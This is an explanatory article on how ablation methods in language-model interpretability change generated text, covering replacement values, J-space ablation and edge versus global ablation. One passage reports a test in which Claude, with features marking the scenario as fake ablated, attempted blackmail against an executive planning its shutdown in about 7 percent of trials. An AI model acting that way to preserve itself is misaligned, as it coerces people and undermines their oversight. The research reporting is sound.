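# How Ablating Parts of a Language Model Changes the Text It Writes: Comparing Transcripts and Attributing the Differences

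## From a change inside the model to a change in its text

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a language model does. Researchers remove the information that the part carries while the model runs, then compare the text the model writes with what it writes normally. For Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude what it is like to be itself in a given moment. While it answered, they suppressed its "J-space", a small set of internal patterns that each correspond to a word the model could go on to say. i-SCOOP, a website that reported on the work, quotes "there's a tug" and "something shifts" from the ordinary answers and calls the ablated answers "mechanical descriptions of tokens being processed". This fits Anthropic's own account that the text stayed fluent but moved to a "flatter, more mechanical register".

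When the same prompt goes through a model with and without an intervention, the intervention may account for only some of the difference between the two texts. In such a pair of answers, the second may be flat because the J-space is missing. But an unmodified model also gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and once an answer has taken a different turn, the rest of it follows from that turn as well as from what happened inside the model. To work out how much the intervention contributed, we need to know how a model gets from a prompt to a text.

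### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Many tokens are whole English words. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and his co-authors point out that a vocabulary also includes word fragments and strings of punctuation, and that "Dog", "DOG" and " dog" with a leading space may all be separate entries. Claude models process the word "crookedly" as three tokens, "cr", "ook" and "edly". When two texts are compared, one changed word can therefore count as several changed tokens, and a token can change without affecting the meaning.

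Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and keeps one such vector at every token position. This running vector is the residual stream. At the start it holds little more than the identity of the token. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. A typical layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", an older name for a simple neural network). *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, sets out the division of labour: attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP block processes the information at each position separately. If h is the residual stream at one position, and one ignores some rescaling steps, a layer computes

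h′ = h + attention(residual streams at this and earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. Its query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine what gets carried across. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a head that is unusually easy to interpret. At words with British spelling, such as "colour" or "centre", its weights fall on nearby words such as "Australian" or "Canadian", and it appears to add a representation of the corresponding country to the residual stream at the British-spelled word. An MLP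 block is a large set of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own vector when active.

Ablation is possible because every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream. A researcher can remove one contribution and leave the others unchanged at that point in the computation, though what to replace it with is a separate question. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so a change to the residual stream at one position can affect that position and those after it, but not those before it.

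The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *J-Space* ran the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Gemma, a small open Google model with 34 layers, and decoded the residual stream at intermediate layers as though each were the last. Around layer 15 the decoded words were fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Decoding a vector this way does not prove that the model uses the decoded content, but Gurnee and colleagues found a similar dependence on depth by intervening. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 and, at one layer at a time, replaced the internal value for the intermediate result 21 with the value for another number. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the replacement changed the model's answer around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. For the next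 intermediate result, 42, the effective layer was around 79. A null result at one depth is therefore weak evidence about other depths, and a report of an ablation has to state its scope, meaning the layers and token positions it covered.

### From scores to a transcript

After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these numbers logits, or simply scores. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

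p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, and together they form the next-token distribution.

In this formula, the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to one token's score doubles its probability relative to each of the others. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the other tokens then become less likely even though their scores haven't changed. So if a token becomes less likely under ablation, a reader can't tell from its probability alone whether the ablation lowered that token's score or raised another's.

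The model itself stops at the distribution. To get text out of it, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text to obtain the distribution for the position after that. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer, or until it reaches a length limit. The probability of a particular continuation x(1), x(2), ..., x(n) is the product of the probabilities along the way:

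P(x(1), ..., x(n) | prompt) = p(x(1) | prompt) × p(x(2) | prompt, x(1)) × ... × p(x(n) | prompt, x(1), ..., x(n−1)).

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already drawn.

The researcher controls how much chance enters at each step. Before applying softmax, the program can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero, by convention, the program skips the draw and always takes the most likely token. A rollout is one sampled continuation. A transcript is the prompt plus everything the model wrote in a run, including any visible reasoning.

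Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can carry information past an ablation. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems, and its scores held up much better when it wrote out the intermediate steps than when it had to answer directly. They interpret this as written steps taking over work that the model would otherwise do in the J-space. That seems plausible, since a written number is available at every later position whether or not the internal pattern for it survives. The same process can spread a difference as well as repair one. If the ablated model draws one unusual word early on, that word influences everything after it, just as it would if the unablated model had happened to draw it.

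### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. Ablation removes information from those values by replacing some of them with uninformative ones, whereas steering adds a chosen direction to them. Changing the prompt gives the same model a different input, and retraining changes the weights, so the change persists in every later run.

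Some interventions remove one internal pattern and add another. In an example from Anthropic's summary, Claude answers "8" when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but answers "6" when researchers replace its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". This swap is easier to interpret than an ablation because researchers can predict a specific new answer and check whether the model gives it. If they remove "spider" and put in nothing informative, they can predict only that "8" should become less likely, not what the model will write instead. The result is even harder to check in open-ended prose, where there is no correct answer to begin with.

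An experiment therefore has at least two conditions, baseline and ablated, and usually some controls. As a simple example of comparing them, suppose a model has read a description of a situation and has to sum it up in one word. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three tokens have any probability at this position.

| Next token | Baseline model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| "test" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
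| "real" | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "odd" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The prompt is the same in both columns, so the intervention causes all of the difference between them. "Real" has replaced "test" as the most likely word, and "odd" is where it was. For a real model, the full table would have one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each position in the text would have its own table.

### Three things to compare

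Researchers who say an ablation "changed the output" may mean any of three things, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

They may mean the next-token distributions, which are the two columns of the table. Gurnee and colleagues print several such pairs for passages of ordinary text. In one, the likely next word depends on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. With the J-space suppressed, the model still predicts a plausible continuation, but a more generic one. They also count how often the most likely token stays the same across a large body of text, a convenient summary that misses any shift too small to change which token is most likely. Comparing distributions on the same text involves no random draw, but it covers only one next token at a time, on a text that somebody has chosen in advance.

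Or they may mean two transcripts, as in the opening example. A transcript can show things that a single distribution can't, such as tone, the order of an argument, or a plan that develops over several paragraphs, and a reader can notice changes that nobody thought to look for. But each transcript is only one sample from many possible texts. Even in the toy case, running each model once can produce "test" both times, which makes the ablation seem to have done nothing. The baseline can also produce "real" and the ablated model "test", which is the reverse of how the ablation changed the probabilities.

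The last option is to compare how often something happens across many rollouts under each condition. In the toy case, the share of runs that give "test" will settle near 0.60 for the baseline and 0.40 for the ablated model as the number of runs grows. With longer texts, the researchers need a rule for what counts, and the rate doesn't measure anything the rule leaves out. But comparing rates can reveal changes that a single pair of transcripts would probably hide. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The unablated model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers ablated the patterns associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional", which had marked the scenario as staged, the model attempted blackmail in about 7 percent of trials, according to i-SCOOP. At that rate,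 about 93 percent of ablated transcripts contain no blackmail, so a researcher who sampled one transcript from each condition would most likely have concluded that the ablation made no difference to this behaviour. The researcher also couldn't have found the rate from the distribution at any one position, because it includes blackmail attempts that begin with many different words and at many points in the text.

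## What an ablation puts in place of the original value

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream at every position. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so a researcher who ablates the head still has to put some vector in its place. Even zero is a value that later layers respond to as they would to any other. Every ablation is therefore a replacement, and the text that follows depends on both the value removed and the value put in.

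### Replacing the output of a whole component

Let a(x) be the output of a component, such as one head, when the model reads the text x. The usual replacements, with definitions that follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by Li and Janson (2024), are these:

| Ablation | Value put in place of a(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
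| Mean | μ, the average of a(x′) over a set of reference texts x′ | What does it do if the component gives the same typical output whatever the text? |
| Resample | a(x′) for one other text x′, drawn at random | What does it do if the component responds to the wrong text? |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that harms the model's predictions least | How well can the model do with no information from the component about this particular text? |

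The optimal constant has the formula

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the full model's prediction, M(x; a) is the prediction with a in the component's place, and L is a loss that grows as the two move apart. No closed formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent.

Researchers often choose the other text for a resample ablation so that it closely matches the original, which is called counterfactual ablation. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", they use the same sentence with different names. This removes the information about who is in the sentence and keeps most of the rest, including that a name should come next.

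Mean ablation removes only the part of a head's output that is specific to the current text, while zero ablation also removes the head's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes the output as a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the mean over the reference texts and δ(x) is the current text's deviation from it. If a head averages 5 along some direction and gives 5.4 on the current text, mean ablation removes 0.4 and zero ablation removes all 5.4.

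Whether the constant 5 counts as information depends on what the ablation is meant to test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. The only information the model uses from one of its internal connections is the tokens' positions, which are the same in every text. Resampling that connection from another text therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it removes the position information and the model fails. The paper concludes that in the example with Mary and John, zero ablation also tests the machinery that makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences tests only how the model picks the right name once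 it is going to produce one. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation in its benchmark tests to find out whether performance survives complete removal of a head, and it treats a large drop as evidence only about that.

### Removing one direction

Often the target is a single direction in the residual stream, one that seems to stand for some concept. If h is the residual stream at one position and v is a vector of length one, the ablated value is

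h′ = h − (h · v) v.

The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

If a residual stream has only two dimensions, with h = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product h · v is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The part of h that lies along v is therefore 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), and subtracting it leaves h′ = (1.6, −1.2). Nothing remains along v, since h′ · v = 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Both h and h′ extend 2 along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to v. A component that reads only from v now receives zero, while one that reads only from the other direction receives the same input as before. Later layers can write along v again, which is one reason to repeat the removal over several layers.

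This is zero ablation applied to one direction, so it raises the same question about the constant part. If the residual stream usually extends 3 along v, a value of 0 there is unusual. A variant that Li and Janson use in one of their tests keeps the mean:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v.

With a mean of 3 along v, the formula subtracts only 1 × v from h, which gives (3.4, 1.2). The new vector's component along v equals the mean, so that component no longer carries anything specific to the current text.

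### When the replacement disturbs the model

Training fits a model's later layers to the values that earlier components produce. If a head's output along some direction always stayed near 5 during training, the later layers never received a 0 there, and training did not shape how they respond to one. Researchers call such a value out of distribution. When an ablation sets the output to 0, the model's text may change because the later layers received an unfamiliar input, even if the head carried no information that mattered.

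Li and Janson call the loss of information about the present text deletion, and the insertion of false information spoofing. In spoofing, the replacement value may lead the model to treat the text as a different one, or it may contradict what other components carry and make later activations incoherent. Only deletion shows what the component contributes, but the two effects are mixed together in the transcript, where either can make an answer vague.

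The mean can also be a value that a component never produces. If a head gives +5 on questions and −5 on statements, its mean is 0, which it gives on neither. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that zero and mean ablation can both push activations out of distribution, and its main analysis uses counterfactual values instead. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) hints at the size of the problem. Mean-ablating the 1 percent of units most involved in grammatical agreement lowered accuracy by 7.88 percent on average, but doing the same to randomly chosen units still lowered it by 5.82 percent.

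Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing by replacing the original value with a*, the constant that does the least harm on average. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they do at least as much harm as a*. Resampling draws a different value each time, but each of those values, used as a constant, would do at least as much harm on average as a*, so resampling does too. None of these replacements carries information about the current text, so Li and Janson attribute any harm beyond that of a* to spoofing.

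They measured that harm on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. They ablated its attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time with each method and recorded how far the predictions moved from those of the full model. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method when researchers can construct good pairs of sentences.

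| Ablation | Harm under optimal ablation as a share of harm under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much harm as replacing the value with the best constant, and mean ablation did about three times as much. The ranking under zero ablation also agreed least with the ranking under counterfactual ablation.

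Some of what Li and Janson count as spoofing in the figure for zero may be the loss of information common to all the prompts, which is how Miller and colleagues would describe it. All the prompts in this test call for a name, so a constant tuned on them can still carry the information that a name comes next, as can the mean, whereas zero removes it. Comparing the tuned constant with the mean is less affected by this problem, because both come from the same prompts. In that comparison, about two thirds of the measured harm came from the choice of constant.

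Other experiments found much smaller differences between replacement values. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points. In a test of factual recall with GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same component ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and a swap of values between prompts.

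*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* offers a reason why results vary. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.988 or above. The mean activations in these models were nearly zero, so the two methods put in nearly the same value. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means were often well away from zero. Since Li and Janson worked with GPT-2, their ninefold difference may not carry over to a model whose means are close to zero. Checking the size of the mean takes little compute and shows in advance whether the choice between zero and mean ablation is likely to matter.

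How much the replacement value matters also depends on the measure. *Through the Looking Glass* tested one set of components by removing it, and then by keeping it and replacing everything else. The choice among zero, mean and resample changed the result by seven points in the first test and by thirty in the second, where zero gave the highest result. Zeroing everything else also removes components that normally push the target token's score down, so the score can end up higher than in the intact model.

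In one experiment, zero ablation pointed to a single attention head as the source of a signal, but mean ablation pointed to none. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of separate "features", on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The aim was to find which attention head in that layer produced a feature that responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Over 2,000 test sequences, zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57 percent, far more than zeroing any other head listed. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 raised the activity by 7 percent, and no head caused a substantial fall. The largest change was a 14 percent rise from head 2, which had made almost no difference under zero ablation.

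This result concerns only one claim about one feature in one layer of one model. Another feature in the same experiment fell by about 30 percent under both methods when the author ablated head 6. The result also doesn't show that mean ablation was right and zero ablation was wrong. The author computed the mean over the test sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3's output encodes the presence of a repetition in each sequence, its mean still carries part of that information. The feature could then stay active under mean ablation even if head 3 were its source.

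### What changes when the model writes freely

Most of these comparisons used short prompts with one correct next word. Letting the model write several paragraphs adds difficulties of its own.

For mean ablation, the researcher has to choose which texts to average over. In the experiments with names, Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, even though all the sentences came from the same few templates. Open-ended writing has no such template. Suppose a researcher suspects that a head gives a model's answers their personal tone, and computes the mean over a hundred of the model's ordinary answers. Those answers all have the personal tone, so the mean reflects it too, and the ablated answers may sound just as personal as before. A mean over encyclopedia articles could remove the tone. A report of a mean ablation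 is therefore incomplete unless it names the texts used.

Resample ablation works well when the two texts match token for token. For example, if the seventh token of each sentence is a name, the value from one name replaces the value from the other. Li and Janson note that counterfactual ablation relies heavily on this match. Generated text doesn't preserve the match. By the fortieth token of an answer, the model may be in the middle of a word where the donor text has a full stop, so the ablation inserts a value suited to the end of a sentence. A researcher can instead draw values from random positions, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does in one of its checks, but each draw adds randomness to that from sampling tokens.

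Whatever the replacement is, the program applies it at every new token, so an ablation that looks harmless on a single next word can visibly damage a page of text. Suppose an ablation changes the chosen token at only one position in a hundred, independently each time. The chance that a 300-token answer has no changes is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The effect also accumulates inside the model, because attention at each new position draws on earlier positions that the ablation has already altered.

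Two replacements may also damage the predictions to a similar degree but change the text in different ways. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found signs of this in text from a small Gemma model, though it replaced weights instead of activations. Replacing the weights with their overall average gave nearly the same result as replacing them with zero, because that average was tiny. Using row or column averages kept the conditions in much the same order of severity but made surface features of the text vary more.

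### The J-space ablation, step by step

The ablation behind the flattened answers in *A global workspace in language models* removes directions, and it chooses them afresh at every position. The directions come from the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, which assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream at that layer would change the model's final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. In symbols,

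J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for all positions t′ at or after t.

Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix gives one vector per token. Pushing along the vector for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later. Because the effect is averaged over prompts, the vector reflects a general disposition to output the word rather than how one prompt uses it. If the residual stream has a large component along this vector, the lens lists "spider" among the words the model is disposed to output. On Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, "spiders" tops the list for the open model Qwen when the question is about the legs of the animal that spins webs. The page also offers lenses for Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS models.

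There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they typically span all of it. Removing every one would leave nothing, so the researchers remove only the few that are most active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a procedure that comes to this:

1. Run the unmodified model on the text and note its ten most likely next tokens at each position.
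2. Run the model again. At the first layer of a chosen band, find the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors at each position.
3. Spare any vector whose token is among the ten noted at that position in the first step.
4. Set the residual stream's projection onto each of the remaining vectors to zero, as with v in the example above, and pass the result on.
5. Do the same at every layer up to the end of the band, then let the remaining layers run normally.

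To write text, the program repeats all five steps for each new token.

The third step is there because the J-lens picks out words the model may say soon as well as words it is only using to reason. Without that step, the ablation would often remove the word the model was about to write, and the text would change for a trivial reason. The step is meant to limit the ablation to unspoken content, such as "spider" when the answer is "8".

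Gurnee and colleagues compare light, medium and heavy ablations that differ only in which layers they cover. For the questions about experience, they used layers 38 to 54 on their scale of 0 to 100, which is the first third of the range in which they find workspace-like content. Ablating more vectors per position or later layers tended to make the answers incoherent, which limits how strong the ablation can be.

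Anyone repeating the procedure also has to decide whether to remove overlapping vectors one at a time or all at once. In the two-dimensional example, removing v = (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 2) left (1.6, −1.2). Removing a second direction, w = (1, 0), then leaves (0, −1.2), whose component along v is −0.96, so removing w has brought back some of v with the opposite sign. Removing v and w together leaves (0, 0). With ten overlapping vectors at each position, the two approaches can give noticeably different results.

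Because the procedure sets projections to zero, it may also produce strange values, though perhaps less so than ablating a whole head. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that only about 25 J-lens vectors, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, are meaningfully active at a typical position in these layers, so a low value along any one of them is common. It is less usual for up to ten of the strongest to be zero together, at every position and across several consecutive layers. That could disturb the model regardless of what those directions represent, so the researchers also ran control interventions of the same size in other directions.

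## Global ablation and edge ablation

The J-space ablation changes the residual stream, so every later component receives the changed values. Zeroing an attention head's output also affects every later component. But a researcher can instead replace only what the head passes to one later component, while the others receive its real output. The two head ablations can produce different text even if they use the same head and replacement value.

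### The model as a graph

To ablate one connection, a researcher first has to separate it from the others. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If one ignores the rescaling steps again, the input to a component v is

x(v) = e + Σ a(u), for all components u before v,

where e is the token's initial vector and a(u) is the output of u. Each term of the sum is a separate contribution, as though every earlier component had its own line to v. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and these lines as edges. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the facts a model has learned, an edge runs from u to v whenever the output of u contributes to the input of v.

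Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, represented GPT-2 small this way. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Together with the input and the output, that makes 158 nodes, which form 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer don't feed into each other, so removing those 66 pairs per layer, or 792 in all, leaves 11,611 edges. A finer graph would also split each head's input into separate query, key and value inputs.

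A global ablation of u puts a replacement value r in place of a(u) in the input of every later component, including the output. An edge ablation from u to v changes the input of v alone:

x′(v) = x(v) − a(u) + r.

Every other component still receives a(u). Cutting all the edges that leave u is the same as ablating u globally.

An edge ablation can still affect much of the model, because component v computes a different output from its changed input and passes that output to everything after it. But on a given text, any effect of the ablation has to go through v.

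Miller and colleagues call the two kinds node ablation and edge ablation. They also describe a more specific kind that ablates a single path from the model's input to its output. The number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical, and they leave it out of their experiments.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A model with two components shows how the results differ. Component A gives the value 2. Component B multiplies the value it receives from A by 3, so it gives 6. The output is A + B = 8. Ablation replaces a value with zero.

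| Ablation | B receives | Output receives from A | B gives | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| A, globally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Edge from A to B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| Edge from A to output | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −2 |

The global ablation removes A's value everywhere, so it measures A's total effect. Cutting the edge from A to the output measures the direct effect, which is the part that doesn't pass through any other component. Cutting the edge from A to B measures the indirect effect, which is the part that reaches the output through other components, because B is the only component in between. In a real model, a researcher would have to cut every edge from A except the one to the output to measure the whole indirect effect. Cutting only one of those edges measures the part that goes through the component it leads to.

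In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, −2 − 6 = −8, because the model only adds and multiplies by constants. If the output were A × B instead, it would start at 12 and each of the three ablations would bring it to 0, so the direct, indirect and total effects would all be −12. Transformers multiply queries by keys, pass the results through a softmax and rescale the residual stream, so the effects of separate edges may not add up to the total in a transformer either.

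Papers use different names for these effects. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses "indirect effect" for the change in the result when a researcher replaces the value on any one edge. The −2 above is the direct effect of A, but in that paper's terms it is the indirect effect of the edge from A to the output.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in the open model Pythia-1.4B that helps to continue sequences, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They describe their test, "direct effect mean ablation", as replacing the head's output with its mean and then, at the end of the model, subtracting the mean and adding the original output back. In the example, with zero as the replacement, this would give B = 0 and an output of 2 + 0 = 2. By the usual definitions, that isolates the indirect effect. The description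 may have the two values the wrong way round, but interpreting the result requires knowing which components received the replacement, and the test's name doesn't make that clear.

### Scope is a separate choice

Some researchers also use "global" for an ablation that covers all layers and token positions. That kind of scope is separate from the choice between global and edge ablation. A researcher can ablate a head globally at a single token position, or cut one edge at every position.

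*The Pain Axis* (2026) used about the widest scope possible for ablating a direction. It edited the weights to project a direction associated with expressions of distress out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, then checked at each layer during generation that nothing remained along that direction. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) used a narrower scope, mean-ablating one direction at every position but only in a chosen band of layers. In 19 instruction-tuned models, this left between −0.03 and 0.15 of the influence that a model's answer to one question had on its answer to the next, while ablating a random direction left 0.75 to 1.06. Both experiments are global in the sense of the A and B example, because every later component received the changed residual stream.

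### Removing the same signal globally and locally

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, compared the two kinds of ablation on the same connections in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect-object task, in which the model should continue a prompt like the one about Mary and John with the name that has appeared only once. Their 256 prompts came from 15 templates and used 106 names.

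They removed less than a head's whole output. Before the softmax, an attention head scores each pair of positions i and j with a matrix Ω that combines its query and key matrices. Franco and Crovella broke this matrix into 64 pieces, each of which looks for one direction u(k) at position i and one direction v(k) at position j:

score(i, j) = Σ σ(k) × (x(i) · u(k)) × (v(k) · x(j)), for k = 1 to 64,

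where σ(k) is the strength of piece k. Usually 20 pieces or fewer, and often just two or three, accounted for nearly all of the score. The signal on an edge is the part of the earlier head's output that lies along the directions these few pieces look for. It is what the later head uses from the earlier one to decide where to attend.

For a global ablation, Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal from the earlier head's output, which could affect all later components. For a local ablation, they subtracted the same signal from the input of the later head alone. They also tried adding the signal a second time in both settings, which they call boosting. As a control, they removed or boosted the same number of directions, chosen at random from those the later head was not using. They measured the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name before and after each intervention.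 The interventions were small, and a local one generally left the cosine similarity between the old and new residual streams above 0.999.

For almost all the edges tested, ablating the signal made the model worse at the task and boosting it made the model better, as expected. Both results together are stronger evidence than ablation alone, because general damage to the model could explain a drop in performance but would hardly explain an improvement.

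The two versions differed most clearly at head (9,6), which is head 6 in layer 9 and one of three heads known to copy the correct name to the output. When Franco and Crovella removed its incoming signals globally, the score of the correct name fell. When they removed the same signals only at the input of (9,6), the score rose, and boosting them there lowered the score. The local ablation did reduce the head's attention scores, as intended, and the more they fell, the more the score of the correct name rose.

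The two results are compatible if other heads use the same signals. Suppose the model in the table had a third component C that passes on −A. The output would then be 2 + 6 − 2 = 6. Cutting the edge from A to C would raise it to 8, while ablating A globally would still bring it to 0. Similarly, a signal may help the model through several heads and hurt it slightly through (9,6). Franco and Crovella suggest only that (9,6) has a different role from the other two copying heads and needs further study.

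A second disagreement concerned two heads in the first layer, (0,9) and (0,11). Removing all their outgoing signals globally did substantial harm, and removing both heads' signals did more than removing just one head's. Removing the signals only at the receiving heads had a smaller effect. Franco and Crovella take this as a sign of redundant paths. In other cases this local ablation had the larger effect, presumably because when the change is made at the source, components between the sending and receiving heads modify the signal before it arrives.

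These comparisons cover only edges between attention heads, on one task in one small model. The tracing method also selected edges that raise an attention score, so the results can't show how often global and edge ablation would disagree on edges in general. They do show that the effect of a global ablation can have the opposite sign from the effect of ablating one of the edges it includes.

A later method from the same group produces much smaller traces. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) report that the average trace for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small shrank from 639 edges with an earlier version to 154. They attribute the difference largely to components that the earlier method included unnecessarily. They also found that different prompt formats produce distinctly different traces. The order of the two names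 mattered most in GPT-2, while lower-level changes of wording mattered most in the small model Pythia-160M. An edge that carries a signal in one sentence may therefore carry little in a close paraphrase.

### Cutting edges to change what a model writes

In 2023, Li and colleagues tried using edge ablation to make GPT-2 small write fewer toxic continuations without harming the rest of its writing. They cut edges instead of whole components because one component often does several jobs. The head that Gould and colleagues studied, for example, helps with acronyms as well as sequences. But cutting an edge separates two jobs only if they depend on different edges. If that head does both jobs by writing directly to the output, they share an edge and can't be separated this way.

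To choose which edges to cut, Li and colleagues gave each edge a weight w between 0 and 1. The receiving component got w × (real value) + (1 − w) × (replacement value), so a weight of 1 left the edge intact and a weight of 0 cut it. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to make the model predict ordinary web text well and toxic forum comments badly, while cutting as few edges as possible. They then rounded every weight to 0 or 1. This cut 12 of the 11,611 edges when the replacement value was zero, and 84 when it was the mean.

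They measured toxicity by having the model continue toxic prompts and scoring the continuations from 0 to 1 with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. To measure how much ablation harmed the model's predictions on other text, they used its loss on that text, which is lower when the model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability.

| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
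|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned for the same aims | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 edges lowered toxicity by two fifths on the worst prompts, those where the original model's continuations scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.016, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 1.6 percent. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity, but afterward the model could no longer properly continue ordinary text that came after something toxic.

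Cutting 84 edges lowered the loss on ordinary text, possibly because the procedure had tuned its choice of edges on text from the same source. It also slightly lowered the loss on held-out toxic comments, from 4.954 to 4.895, although the procedure was meant to raise it. The model was slightly better at predicting toxic text written by others, even though its own continuations were less toxic. An ablation's measured effect on fixed text can therefore differ from its effect on generated text.

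Li and colleagues note that cutting the edges did not eliminate the toxicity, that zero and the mean may be poor replacement values, and that a finer graph would allow more precise cuts. They also say they should have compared their method with stronger alternatives. They compared it with ways of retraining the model, and they don't show whether cutting 12 other edges would have worked as well.

Later studies test that more directly. They usually rank edges by a quick estimate called edge attribution patching instead of learning a weight for each. The estimate for an edge from u to v is

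(replacement value of u − real value of u) · (gradient of the result with respect to the input of v).

The estimate multiplies the change in what the edge carries by how sensitive the result is to that change. One gradient calculation covers all the edges, whereas cutting them one by one would take thousands of runs, but the estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, which can fail for large changes. The version in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

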